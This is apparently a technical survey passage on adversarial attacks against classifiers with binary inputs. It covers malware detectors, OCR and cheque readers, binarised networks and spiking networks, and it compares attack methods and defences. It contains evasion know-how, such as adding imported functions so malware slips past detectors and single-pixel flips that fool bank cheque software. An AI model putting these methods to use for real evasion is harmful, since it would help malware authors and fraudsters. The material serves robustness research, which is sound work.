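A black-and-white image of a digit has 784 bits and a list of software features may have about 20,000, compared with 138,720 for an N-MNIST recording. These inputs are small enough that an attacker can test individual flips on the network instead of estimating their effect from a gradient. If the network is small too, a solver can sometimes find the smallest set of flips that causes a misclassification.

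### Adding features to malware

Many malware detectors describe a program by a list of binary features. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, used one bit for each of 22,761 Windows functions, where a 1 means that the program calls that function. The attacker wants the detector to label a malicious program as harmless while keeping it able to do damage. The attacks therefore flip bits only from 0 to 1, since adding a call need not change what the program does, while removing one could break it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that adding is also easier, because ready-made tools can add sections to a finished program, while removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who bought the malware may not have.

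Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four attacks. Each runs for 50 steps and returns the candidate feature list with the highest loss, counting the original as a candidate.

- Deterministic rounding takes sign steps of 0.02 on a continuous copy of the features, rounds the copy once at the end with a threshold of 0.5, and restores any original feature that the rounding removed. Unlike continuous-discrete PGD, it computes its gradients at the fractional copy.
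- Randomised rounding takes the same steps but draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. An entry of 0.7 then becomes a 1 with a probability of 70 percent.
- Bit gradient ascent moves directly from one binary list to another. With $m$ features and gradient $g$, it flips every bit for which $(1 - 2x_j)\,g_j \ge \lVert g \rVert_2 / \sqrt{m}$, then restores the original features. The right-hand side is the root mean square of the gradient's entries.
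- Bit coordinate ascent flips only the bit with the largest value of $(1 - 2x_j)\,g_j$ at each step, so it can add at most 50 features.

Suppose a program lacks all of five features, and the loss has a constant gradient of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 with respect to them. The root mean square is 0.32, so bit gradient ascent adds only the first feature. Bit coordinate ascent adds the first four, one per step. Both rounding methods also add the first four, because 50 steps of 0.02 raise each of their entries from 0 to 1. The random thresholds make no difference here because they matter only for features whose gradient changes sign during these steps, which leaves their entries between 0 and 1.

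The table gives the percentage of 3,800 malicious test programs that each attack got past each of two detectors. One detector was trained normally, and the other was trained on examples from the randomised rounding attack.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained against randomised rounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Deterministic rounding | 99.7 | 7.0 |
| Randomised rounding | 99.7 | 5.9 |
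| Bit gradient ascent | 99.7 | 5.9 |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 41.7 | 6.8 |
| Earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues | 99.7 | 35.0 |

These evasion rates include programs that the detector missed even without an attack, so they are slightly higher than success rates. Bit coordinate ascent succeeded on about 37 percent of the programs that the ordinary detector originally caught.

The limit of 50 added features may not fully explain this low figure, because the attack by Grosse and colleagues works in a similar way and reached 99.7 percent. The published formula for bit coordinate ascent can also get stuck. If the highest-scoring feature is one the program already has, the attack removes it, the add-only rule restores it, and the next step picks it again. This would fit the training results, in which bit coordinate ascent produced only about one distinct version of each malicious program,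 compared with about four for randomised rounding. Scoring only the features the program lacks would avoid the problem.

Training against randomised rounding gave the most robust detector, although it raised the share of harmless programs flagged as malware from 8.2 to 11.8 percent. The detector was less robust to other attacks. The method of Grosse and colleagues, which increases the network's output for "harmless" rather than its loss, got 35 percent of the malware past it.

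Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, later attacked an Android malware detector that had also trained against randomised rounding. Their σ-binary attack minimises the loss together with a smooth approximation of the number of flips. With no limit on that number, it succeeded on 99.45 percent of the malware. The two studies use different programs and features, but the later result suggests that the 2018 figures reflect weak attacks more than a strong defence.

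The rounding method can also greatly affect an attack's success rate. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which spreads small fractional changes over many features, against an undefended detector. The attack succeeded on 49 percent of the malware with the better of deterministic and randomised rounding, and on 100 percent with their own method, Prioritized Binary Rounding. Like the search over flips in continuous-discrete PGD, this method is designed to keep the attack successful with as few flips as possible.

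Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not report how many features their attacks added. The number could be large, because sign steps ignore the size of the gradient. A large number matters less for malware than for images, since nobody looks at the program's contents. Large changes are also often unnecessary. Against an undefended Android detector, σ-binary succeeded on more than 90 percent of the malware by changing fewer than 10 features.

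### Testing pixels one at a time

Text recognition systems often convert a scan to pure black and white before reading it. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes gradient-free attacks on such systems. The attacker can submit images and see the probability the system assigns to each possible answer, but does not know the system's structure or weights.

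The simplest version of the attack tries every pixel. If $F_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$ for image $x$, the gain from flipping pixel $p$ is

$$F_y(x) - F_y(x \text{ with } p \text{ flipped}).$$

The attack flips the pixel with the largest gain, then measures all the gains again because each flip may change the gains of other pixels. It stops when the model's prediction changes or it reaches the limit on flips. Seven flips on an MNIST digit take about 7 × 784 = 5,488 queries. The attack can also flip pixels in the middle of a white or black area, where a reader would easily notice them.

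The full attack, SCAR, mainly tests pixels on the border between black and white, meaning those with at least one of their eight neighbours in the other colour. After each flip, it first tests the eight neighbours of the flipped pixel and any pixels that had a large gain before, to avoid measuring every gain. If flipping one of these would lower the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.1, SCAR flips the best of them. Otherwise it tests all the border pixels and flips the best one, even if the gain is small.

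Balkanski and colleagues limited the number of flips to a fifth of the average number of foreground pixels per character, or 20 flips for a digit drawn with 100 pixels. The simple version fooled a convolutional network for MNIST on 80 percent of the images with at most 7 flips. SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries, and both succeeded on nearly all the images. SimBA, an attack that tests pixels in random order and keeps any flip that helps, succeeded on only about 40 percent because it ran out of flips. A test on an image of the word "idle" helps explain this weakness, since flipping most pixels made the system more confident in the correct answer.

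The attack also worked on software in use. Tesseract, an open-source text reader, misread about half of 100 printed four-letter words as another English word after a single flip. Bank software for reading cheques was harder to attack because it reads the amount in digits and in words separately and flags any mismatch. The attack made both readings give the same wrong amount on 19 of 111 cheques.

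No attack can guarantee success with few flips on every classifier. Balkanski and colleagues prove that some two-class linear classifier requires at least $\sqrt{d}/8$ flips on average for a random image with $d$ pixels. For an image the size of an MNIST digit, however, this is only 3.5 flips, so the theorem does not rule out small attacks.

### SCAR and the gradient attacks on the same digits

Büchel and colleagues compared SCAR with three white-box attacks on MNIST digits in pure black and white. The three were continuous-discrete PGD; SpikeFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary; and probabilistic PGD, which adjusts the probability that each bit is 1. The target was a non-spiking convolutional network with 99.12 percent accuracy. Time, queries and flips are medians per image.

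| Attack | Flips | Queries | Time (s) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | 7 | 1,175 | 1.14 | 100.00 |
| SpikeFool | 14 | 11 | 0.08 | 99.90 |
| Probabilistic PGD | 23 | 275 | 0.54 | 99.70 |
| Continuous-discrete PGD | 50 | 102 | 0.16 | 98.89 |

All four attacks succeed almost every time, so the useful differences are in how many pixels they flip and how much computation they need. SCAR needed half as many flips as SpikeFool and a seventh as many as continuous-discrete PGD, although it used the least information about the network. The gradient attacks therefore flip many pixels unnecessarily. Even SCAR's 7 flips may be more than the minimum, because it favours border pixels to make its changes less noticeable.

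The table may understate how sparse SpikeFool's perturbations can be. It includes only one setting of the parameter that controls sparsity, and on gesture recordings a stricter setting reduced the median number of flips by about 40 percent.

SCAR used about 107 times as many queries as SpikeFool but took only 14 times as long, because a SCAR query is a single forward pass, whereas SpikeFool also computes gradients. SCAR could probably run faster, since its tests of the border pixels are independent and a graphics processor could evaluate them together. Büchel and colleagues wrote their own version of SCAR from the published pseudocode, so its running time depends partly on their programming.

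They argue that searches of this kind scale badly to event data because the number of queries grows exponentially. This is true of a search through all combinations of flips, but not of SCAR, a greedy search that tests each bit at most once per flip. Its number of queries grows in proportion to the number of bits times the number of flips. Finding 200 flips in an N-MNIST recording with 138,720 bits could still take about 28 million queries, or nearly eight hours at one millisecond each. SCAR's shortcuts would reduce the number, but they rely on differences in gain, and most single flips may leave a spiking network's output spike counts unchanged.

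### Attacks as integer programmes

SCAR shows that an attack can succeed with 7 flips, but it doesn't prove that 6 would fail. That proof requires an exact method, and exact methods work best on networks whose neurons have only two possible outputs.

In a binarised neural network, every weight is −1 or 1, and each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, turn an attack on such a network into an integer programme. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable $h$ that is either 0 or 1. If its weighted sum $a$ always lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, the constraints are

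$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1 - h).$$

Setting $h = 1$ forces $a$ to lie between 0 and $U$, and setting $h = 0$ forces it to lie between $L$ and 0. The neuron then passes $2h - 1$, which is 1 or −1, to the next layer. With one pair of constraints per neuron, the programme reproduces the whole network. The solver searches for the perturbation that maximises the output of a chosen wrong class minus the output of the class the network originally predicted. The attack succeeds if this difference is positive.

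Only the network is binary in these experiments. The inputs are greyscale images with brightness values between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, for example 0.01. The results therefore give no information about how many flips a binary image can withstand. The same approach could handle flips, however. With a variable $f_j$ that is 1 if the attacker flips bit $j$ and 0 otherwise, the new input is

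$$x'_j = x_j + (1 - 2x_j)\,f_j.$$

This is linear in $f_j$ because $x_j$ is known. The solver could then minimise $\sum_j f_j$ while requiring the wrong class to have the higher output.

Khalil and colleagues compared the integer programme with a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. The true gradient of a binarised network is zero or undefined everywhere, so the gradient attack works on an approximate network that replaces each step function with a ramp. When they varied a single input value in one small example, the outputs of the real and approximate networks changed very differently. On small networks, where the solver could find the best possible attack, the gradient attack often fell well short of it.

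The solver became too slow as networks grew. For MNIST networks with two hidden layers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it took an average of 27 seconds per image with 100 neurons per layer and 777 seconds with 200. Khalil and colleagues therefore also built IProp, a faster method that isn't guaranteed to find the best attack. It chooses desirable outputs for some neurons in the last hidden layer, then works backwards to the input, solving a small integer programme for each layer. It keeps the resulting perturbation only if it improves the attack on the real network. IProp beat the gradient attack on nearly all the networks and values of $\varepsilon$ they tried. It often did better still when it started from the result of running the gradient attack for five seconds.

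A better gradient attack might have narrowed the gap. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) attributes the apparent robustness of binarised networks to gradients that pass poorly through the network. Rescaling the network's outputs during the attack, which leaves its predictions unchanged, brought the success rate close to 100 percent on CIFAR images. Gradients can therefore be useful for attacking these networks, although a high success rate does not show that the perturbations are as small as possible.

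### What an exact minimum reveals

For inputs that really are binary, *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) defines the robustness of an input as the smallest number of bit flips that changes the network's answer. The networks it studies have step-function neurons but can have any real weights. With 0s and 1s as inputs, such a network is equivalent to a logical formula, so a logic solver can check whether any set of fewer than $k$ flips changes the answer. This problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Shi and colleagues also convert some networks into a special type of logical circuit, from which they can read the minimum in time proportional to the circuit's size, although the circuit may be very large.

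An exact minimum shows how far a heuristic attack is from the best possible result. If SCAR needs 7 flips for a certain digit but the true minimum is 3, SCAR makes the network look more than twice as robust as it is on that digit. The minimum also helps to interpret failures. When an attack limited to 10 flips fails, the network may be robust or the attack may be poor. A proof that no set of up to 10 flips works would rule out a poor attack as the cause.

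A solver that runs out of time can still prove a lower bound, such as that an attack needs at least 4 pixel flips. For black-and-white digits, an attacker could even prove this bound by brute force. At one millisecond per query, testing every pair of pixels in a 784-pixel image takes about 5 minutes, and testing every set of three takes about 22 hours. If none of these flips changes the predicted digit, a 7-flip attack is at most 3 flips above the minimum. Testing every set of four would take about six months.

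## Sampling flips from the gradient of a spiking network

For larger event arrays, Liang and colleagues sample the flips directly from the gradient of the spiking network, without keeping a continuous copy of the input. At every step, their attack turns the gradient into probabilities, samples a few flips from them, and computes a new gradient. It stops when the predicted class changes, when the perturbation exceeds a limit, or after 25 steps.

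Each N-MNIST array in this study has 15 bins of 5 milliseconds, for a total of 34,680 bits. The attack computes at most 25 gradients, regardless of the number of bits.

### The gradient-to-spike converter

The converter works in three stages. It divides the size of each gradient entry by the largest one and uses the result as the probability of selecting that bit:

$$p_i = \frac{|g_i|}{\max_j |g_j|}.$$

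The paper says only that the converter scales the sizes to between 0 and 1, and dividing by the largest is the simplest way. The converter then replaces each selected entry with its sign, which gives a change of +1 or −1. Finally, it cancels any change that would turn a 0 into −1 or a 1 into 2. For example, four bits (0, 1, 0, 0) might have gradients (0.9, −0.45, 0.09, −0.9).

| Bit | Value | Gradient | Probability of selection | Effect if selected |
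|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | adds a spike |
| 2 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.5 | removes a spike |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | adds a spike |
| 4 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.0 | none, because the bit is already 0 |

The expected number of flips is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. Without the random selection, the attack would flip the first three bits every time.

Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't affect the sampling, so weak surrogate gradients don't slow the attack down. The number of bits selected depends on how evenly the gradient is spread. If 1,000 bits had gradients of equal size, the converter would select all of them.

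Because the method computes the probabilities before cancelling the impossible changes, a large gradient at a bit that cannot change lowers the other bits' chances of flipping. If the gradient at bit 4 were −9 instead of −0.9, the other probabilities would fall to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and the step would flip nothing 85 percent of the time. Cancelling the impossible changes first would avoid this.

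On N-MNIST, up to about 1,000 bits per recording had a non-zero gradient, and the random selection masked out more than 96 percent of them, leaving about 40 candidates per step. When Liang and colleagues ran the attack without the selection, the perturbations were larger in every case, and on most datasets the attack succeeded less often, especially when it had to reach a particular wrong class. This makes sense, since a gradient is a poor predictor of the effect of flipping 1,000 bits at once.

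The attack applies all the flips of a step to the array at once, so the last step may include many unnecessary ones, and no later search removes them.

### Random flips when the gradient is zero

The converter cannot work when every gradient is zero. In that case a second component, the restricted spike flipper, flips each bit with the same probability γ. These flips are meant to move some neurons close enough to their thresholds for a gradient to appear at the next step.

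Attacks often need this help. With networks trained on squared error, the gradient was zero at the first step for the 130 N-MNIST recordings mentioned earlier, 436 of about 500 MNIST digits and 103 of about 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. A random encoder had turned the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images into spikes.

The loss function may be another cause, besides the surrogate window. Training on squared error usually aims for a firing rate of 1 in the correct output neuron and 0 in the others. If the network reaches these rates exactly, the loss and its derivative are both zero, whatever surrogate the attacker chooses. This could apply to many MNIST digits, which the network classified with 99.27 percent accuracy. A targeted attack avoids this problem because it aims for a particular wrong class, so its loss starts large.

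A large γ usually produced a gradient after one round of random flips, while a small γ needed several. Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, already succeeded close to 100 percent of the time at γ = 0.01. Targeted attacks worked best at γ = 0.05, which Liang and colleagues recommend. Higher values added so much noise that the attack might not converge.

Even the recommended value is high for event data. On N-MNIST it flips an average of 1,734 bits in one step, about 40 times as many as the converter selects. Most of these flips add spikes at random places, since event arrays consist mostly of 0s. Some of the untargeted successes may therefore come from noise alone. A control with the same number of random flips and no gradient steps would show whether they do. The targeted results are better evidence that the gradient matters, because noise is unlikely to produce one particular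 class out of nine.

### The trap under cross-entropy training

The choice of training loss strongly affected targeted attacks. The table gives success rates in percent, with both the converter and the flipper in use.

| Dataset | Untargeted, squared error | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Targeted, squared error | Targeted, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 97.38 | 90.12 | 99.44 | 16.78 |
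| CIFAR10-DVS | 100 | 100 | 86.35 | 82.95 |
| MNIST | 91.31 | 93.16 | 55.33 | 47.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.68 | 98.48 | 99.72 | 40.51 |

Liang and colleagues describe a "trap" region between the decision boundaries of networks trained on cross-entropy. Inside it the gradient is zero, and the output neurons respond the same way however the flipper changes the input. The number of zero gradients at the first step does not predict how often the attack fails. On CIFAR-10 this number was almost the same for both losses, 103 and 105, yet targeted success was 59 percentage points lower with cross-entropy, so the attack must run into the trap after the first step.

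During attacks on N-MNIST, the penultimate layer, which feeds the output neurons, gradually fired fewer spikes in the network trained on squared error. In the network trained on cross-entropy, its number of spikes rose and then stayed constant. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra spikes push the decision boundaries further apart.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Their N-MNIST network has a threshold of 0.3 and a surrogate window of width 0.5, so gradients pass only through neurons with potentials between 0.05 and 0.55. Suppose an output neuron receives 200 spikes in one time step, with an average weight of 0.01. Its potential is 2.0, far outside the window, so it fires and its gradient is zero. If the attack removes half of these spikes, the potential falls to 1.0, but the neuron still fires and the gradient is still zero.

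Cross-entropy may drive neurons into this state during training. The loss passes the output firing rates through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities. Even if the correct neuron fires at every step and the other nine never fire, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of only $e/(e+9)$, or 23 percent. Training therefore keeps changing the potentials after the output is as good as it can be, until they leave the surrogate window. With squared error, the changes end when the rates reach their targets. Liang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

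To fix this, they raise the penultimate layer's threshold while generating the adversarial example. In the calculation above, a threshold that lets only 50 of the 200 spikes through would lower the output potential to 0.5, which is inside the window. The attacker then tests the finished example on the original network, so the change affects only the search.

With a higher threshold, untargeted attacks succeeded almost every time on all four datasets, and targeted attacks succeeded about 100 percent of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the two event datasets, targeted success rose and then fell as the threshold increased, perhaps because too few spikes reached the output layer. The attacker has to find a suitable threshold for each dataset, but this is easy in a white-box setting. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that a network is robust if the threshold has not been tuned.

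### How many flips the limit allows

It is hard to tell how many flips these attacks used. Liang and colleagues report an "average perturbation per point", the $L_2$ size of the perturbation divided by the number of points $N$. With a strict limit of 0.08 on this value, the attack still had a high success rate in most cases, but its targeted success rate on N-MNIST dropped.

If $N$ counts all 34,680 bits, the formula cannot exceed 0.0054 even when every bit flips, so a limit of 0.08 would have no effect. If $N$ counts the 1,156 pixels, the same limit allows about 8,550 flips, a quarter of the array. A root mean square over all the bits would allow only 222 flips, fewer than the flipper makes in a single round at γ = 0.05. The last two readings differ by a factor of almost 40, so the published sizes can't be compared with those of other attacks. Büchel and colleagues later reran the attack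 alongside their own.

### Attacking an image through a random encoder

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker controls an image, which a Poisson encoder turns into random spikes over 15 time steps. The attack therefore has to convert its proposed flips into changes in brightness.

At every step the attack draws new spikes from the current picture and applies the converter or the flipper to them as before. It then averages the changes at each pixel over the 15 time steps and adds the average to that pixel's brightness. If the converter's changes to a pixel add a spike at three time steps and remove none, the pixel becomes 3/15 = 0.2 brighter.

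Because of the rule against impossible flips, a positive gradient brightens bright pixels less than dark ones. A pixel with a brightness of 0.9 already has a spike at about nine time steps out of ten, and the converter can add one only at the rest. If the gradient at that pixel is positive throughout and selects it with probability $p$, the expected change is $0.1p$, compared with $0.9p$ for a pixel with a brightness of 0.1. The flipper changes a pixel of brightness $x$ by $\gamma(1 - 2x)$ on average, so it fades the whole picture towards grey.

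Sharmin and colleagues instead apply sign steps to the brightness itself, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, which can be as small as 2/255. In Liang and colleagues' published update, the smallest change to a pixel is 1/15, or 17 grey levels. The pseudocode lists a scaling factor among its settings, but the update doesn't use it.

Liang and colleagues compare their results on CIFAR-10 with an earlier attack by Sharmin's group, which computed gradients on a non-spiking copy of the network. At a limit of 8/255, their untargeted attack lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, compared with 37.5 for the earlier one. The targeted attacks were about equal, at 19 and 20 points. The comparison is only rough, because Liang's group read the earlier figures off a graph and applied their own limit to the average change, so single pixels could change by more than 8/255.

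A random encoder also complicates the definition of success, because the network may misclassify a picture on one draw and classify it correctly on the next. The pseudocode stops at the first success and includes no test on fresh draws. If the network misclassified each picture the attack tried on only 10 percent of draws, an attack that checked 25 independent draws would still record a success 93 percent of the time. A better measure would be how often the network misclassifies the final picture over many draws.

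### How much robustness comes from the encoder

Much of the robustness in these experiments may come from the encoder's randomness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024) trained spiking networks of the same architecture with either the random encoder described above or direct encoding, which feeds the same brightness values into the network at every time step. Both networks used four time steps and ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

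With direct encoding, accuracy fell from 92 percent on the original images to 0.1 percent under PGD at a limit of 8/255, so the spiking neurons alone gave almost no protection against this attack. With random encoding, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 37 percent when PGD used a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the encoder. When the attacker wrongly assumed direct encoding, the network with the random encoder still classified 76 percent of the images correctly, so an evaluation that leaves the encoder out of the gradient can greatly overstate robustness.

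The protection weakens with more time steps, because the average of many random spikes is close to the original brightness. Accuracy under PGD fell from 37 to 32 percent when the number of steps increased from four to eight. Sharmin and colleagues found the same trend with adversarial images crafted on another network. Cutting the number of steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy on these images by about 5 percentage points and lowered it on the original images by 1.4 points.

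Mukhoty and colleagues and *RSC-SNN* (2024) both explain this by linking random encoding to randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's output over noisy versions of the input. With one time step, let $f(z)$ be the probability that the network gives to some class for the spikes $z$, and let $g(x)$ be its average over all draws from the picture $x$. Then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z \text{ with } z_i = 1) - f(z \text{ with } z_i = 0)\big],$$

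which always lies between −1 and 1. If the brightness values change by a total of $\Delta$, no class probability can change by more than $\Delta$. The prediction is then safe as long as $\Delta$ is less than half the gap between the two most likely classes.

This guarantee covers only very small changes. For $T$ time steps, Mukhoty and colleagues prove a version in which the safe total change is smaller by a factor of $T \cdot 3^{T-1}$, or 108 for four steps. At best, one pixel can then change by one grey level. They expect a tighter bound exists, and a factor of $T$ is enough, because the derivative is a sum of $T$ terms that each lie between −1 and 1. One pixel could then change by up to 31 grey levels. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 adds up to 96, far beyond either guarantee. The 37 percent is therefore an experimental result, and a better attack, such as one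 that averages the gradient over many draws at each step, might lower it.

### Are spiking networks more robust?

Liang and colleagues conclude that spiking networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. They compared the two types on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same layers and images. Attacks on both succeeded at high rates, but those on the spiking networks needed larger perturbations. Adversarial examples crafted on the ordinary networks fooled the spiking ones less than 12 percent of the time.

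Too much else differed for this to be a fair test. The ordinary network received the picture itself, while the spiking network received random spikes. The attacker had true gradients for the ordinary network but surrogate gradients for the spiking one. The attack on the ordinary network repeated the fast gradient sign method, whose steps can be very small, while the attack on the spiking network changed brightness in multiples of 1/15. For most MNIST digits, the attack on the spiking network probably also had to start with random flips. Any of these differences could make the perturbations on the spiking network larger than necessary.

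Another likely explanation for the 12 percent figure is that the attack on the ordinary network stops as soon as that network makes a mistake. Its examples therefore lie just across the decision boundary, and a network with a slightly different boundary will often classify them correctly. When Sharmin and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method on an ordinary network with the maximum allowed perturbation of 8/255, the resulting images reduced a spiking network's accuracy from 89 to 21.5 percent.

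Their own comparison of the two types is better controlled, because it limits changes to 8/255 for every network. The table shows percent accuracy under PGD. In the columns headed "transferred", both networks receive the same images, which were made by attacking a separately trained ordinary network.

| Architecture and dataset | Ordinary, white-box | Spiking, white-box | Ordinary, transferred | Spiking, transferred |
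|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

In the white-box tests the spiking networks are at most 3 points ahead, and on CIFAR-100 they are behind. The transferred images are better evidence of robustness, since a weak gradient in the spiking network cannot affect them. On these images the spiking networks lead by 1 to 7 points. However, this lead may arise partly because images made with an ordinary network work better against ordinary networks, and partly because the spiking networks have a random encoder. Sharmin and colleagues also tested spiking networks converted from ordinary ones and found them no more robust than the originals. These ran for 2,500 time steps, enough for the encoder's randomness to largely average out.

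Another of their experiments suggests that gradients from spiking networks are in fact weaker. They attacked one VGG5 network and tested the images on a separately trained one. PGD images from an ordinary network left a spiking target with 9.7 percent accuracy, while images from another spiking network left it with 17.0 percent. An attacker who wanted to fool a spiking network was thus better off computing gradients on an ordinary one. (The 9.7 percent also differs from the 16.0 percent in the table, although the paper describes both as transfers from an ordinary VGG5, so differences of a few points deserve caution.)

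Later work on images supports the same conclusion. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogate gradients and found that the choice had a large effect on the attack's success, though no single surrogate was worst in every experiment. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) computes gradients from firing rates instead of individual spikes. This attack beat the usual surrogate method, and the paper concludes that leaky integrate-and-fire neurons do not provide strong enough security. But on one defended network in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), it was weaker than an attack that tried several surrogates, leaving 26.5 percent accuracy compared with 19.7 percent.

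In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjust the surrogate during the attack. For each neuron and time step, they track the average distance between the potential and the threshold, and widen the surrogate where this distance is large. This lets neurons far from their thresholds pass a gradient, while keeping the gradient more accurate for neurons close to theirs. The method raised attack success rates against several defences and neuron models, and they conclude that earlier work had significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. Even with these gradients, ordinary PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, so a standard run of 10 or 20 steps may miss many adversarial examples.

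Sparse gradients can also be a sign of real robustness. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* cites a theoretical result that an attack's advantage over random noise grows with the number of non-zero entries in the input gradient. If a network really ignores most of its input, few of the changes an attacker could make will affect the output. Leak may help too, because the effect of a weak disturbance can fade before the neuron fires. Sharmin and colleagues found that a stronger leak raised accuracy on transferred images by 3 to 6 points.

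None of these comparisons between spiking and ordinary networks uses binary event data. An ordinary network can also classify binned event arrays without a random encoder. A fairer test would train both types of network on the same arrays and attack them with the same search over single flips, which needs no gradient from either network.

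## SpikeFool: stepping to the nearest decision boundary

An attacker can use the gradient to rank which bits to try first, but not to determine how many to flip. SpikeFool, the attack that Büchel and colleagues recommend for event data, estimates this number. It treats the network as linear near the current input, calculates the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and flips the highest-ranked bits until the linear model predicts a different class. If the real network still classifies the modified input correctly, the attack repeats the calculation from that input.

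SpikeFool adapts two earlier attacks on photographs. DeepFool finds the nearest boundary, and SparseFool tries to reach it by changing only a few pixels.

### DeepFool's step to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a classifier that has two classes and a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, whose sign gives the class. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is 0. The shortest path to it runs at right angles to the surface, so the smallest perturbation in $L_2$ size is

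$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w,$$

which has length $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_2$. The five-bit classifier used earlier to explain rounding has the weights $(-0.9, -0.4, 0.5, 0.3, -0.2)$ and gives the input $(0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$ a score of 1.0. Here $\lVert w \rVert_2^2 = 1.35$, so the step is $(0.67, 0.30, -0.37, -0.22, 0.15)$. It has a length of 0.86 and lowers the score to exactly 0.

A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool takes several steps. At each step, it approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and computes a new score and gradient there. It stops when the predicted class changes. Because the steps often end on the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

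With more than two classes, DeepFool first has to find the nearest boundary. Let $c$ be the original class. For every other class $k$, the attack computes the difference in score and the difference in gradient,

$$f'_k = f_k(x) - f_c(x), \qquad w'_k = \nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_c(x),$$

and steps towards the class with the smallest distance $|f'_k| / \lVert w'_k \rVert_2$. This need not be the class with the second-highest score. If class A is 4 points behind and its gradient difference has length 2, its boundary is 2 units away. If class B is 6 points behind but its gradient difference has length 6, its boundary is only 1 unit away, so DeepFool moves towards B. The comparison requires a gradient for every class, so a step on a ten-class network takes ten backward passes.

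Unlike PGD, DeepFool does not need the attacker to choose a step size or a limit on the perturbation. On one MNIST network, its average perturbation was a fifth as large as that of the fast gradient sign method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

### SparseFool's solver

DeepFool changes nearly every input value a little, which does not work on a binary array. In the example, rounding its result gives $(1, 0, 1, 1, 0)$, which scores 0.1 and so stays in the original class.

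An attacker who wants few changes can measure the perturbation by its $L_1$ size, the sum of the absolute changes. The shortest step to a flat boundary then changes only the entry with the largest weight. In the example this is bit 1, which would have to rise by $1.0/0.9 = 1.11$. But a bit can rise only from 0 to 1, which again leaves a score of 0.1.

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports that this problem makes the attack fail on most photographs. An $L_1$ version of DeepFool fooled a network trained on ImageNet almost every time while changing only 0.037 percent of the pixels on average. But many of the new values lay outside the valid range of 0 to 255, and clipping them reduced the success rate to 13 percent. Clipping after every step of the attack did not help either.

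SparseFool instead respects the range while it chooses the changes. It runs ordinary DeepFool to find a point $x_B$ just across the boundary and computes the gradient difference $w$ there. It then treats the boundary as the flat surface

$$w \cdot (x - x_B) = 0$$

and returns to the input from which DeepFool started. A simple solver takes the entry with the largest $|w_j|$ and moves it until the input reaches the surface or the entry reaches the end of its range. If the input has not reached the surface, the solver leaves that entry alone and moves the one with the next-largest weight. Once the input reaches the surface, SparseFool tests it on the real network. If the class has not changed, the whole procedure starts again from the new input.

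The real boundary may curve away from this surface. SparseFool therefore lets the attacker aim further, at a parallel surface through

$$x + \lambda\,(x_B - x), \qquad \lambda \ge 1.$$

The solver targets the estimated boundary when $\lambda = 1$ and a point twice as far away when $\lambda = 2$. Larger values of $\lambda$ make the attack succeed more often and in fewer rounds, but they change more pixels.

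SparseFool does not guarantee the fewest possible changes. On CIFAR-10 it changed about 1 percent of the pixels, or 11 to 13 out of 1,024. The one-pixel attack is an evolutionary search that tries changing one pixel, then two, and so on. It needed to change only about two pixels, but took roughly 270 times as long per image.

### Three changes for spiking networks

Büchel and colleagues turned SparseFool into SpikeFool by limiting each entry to between 0 and 1, rounding the solver's output in every iteration, and giving DeepFool's steps a minimum size η.

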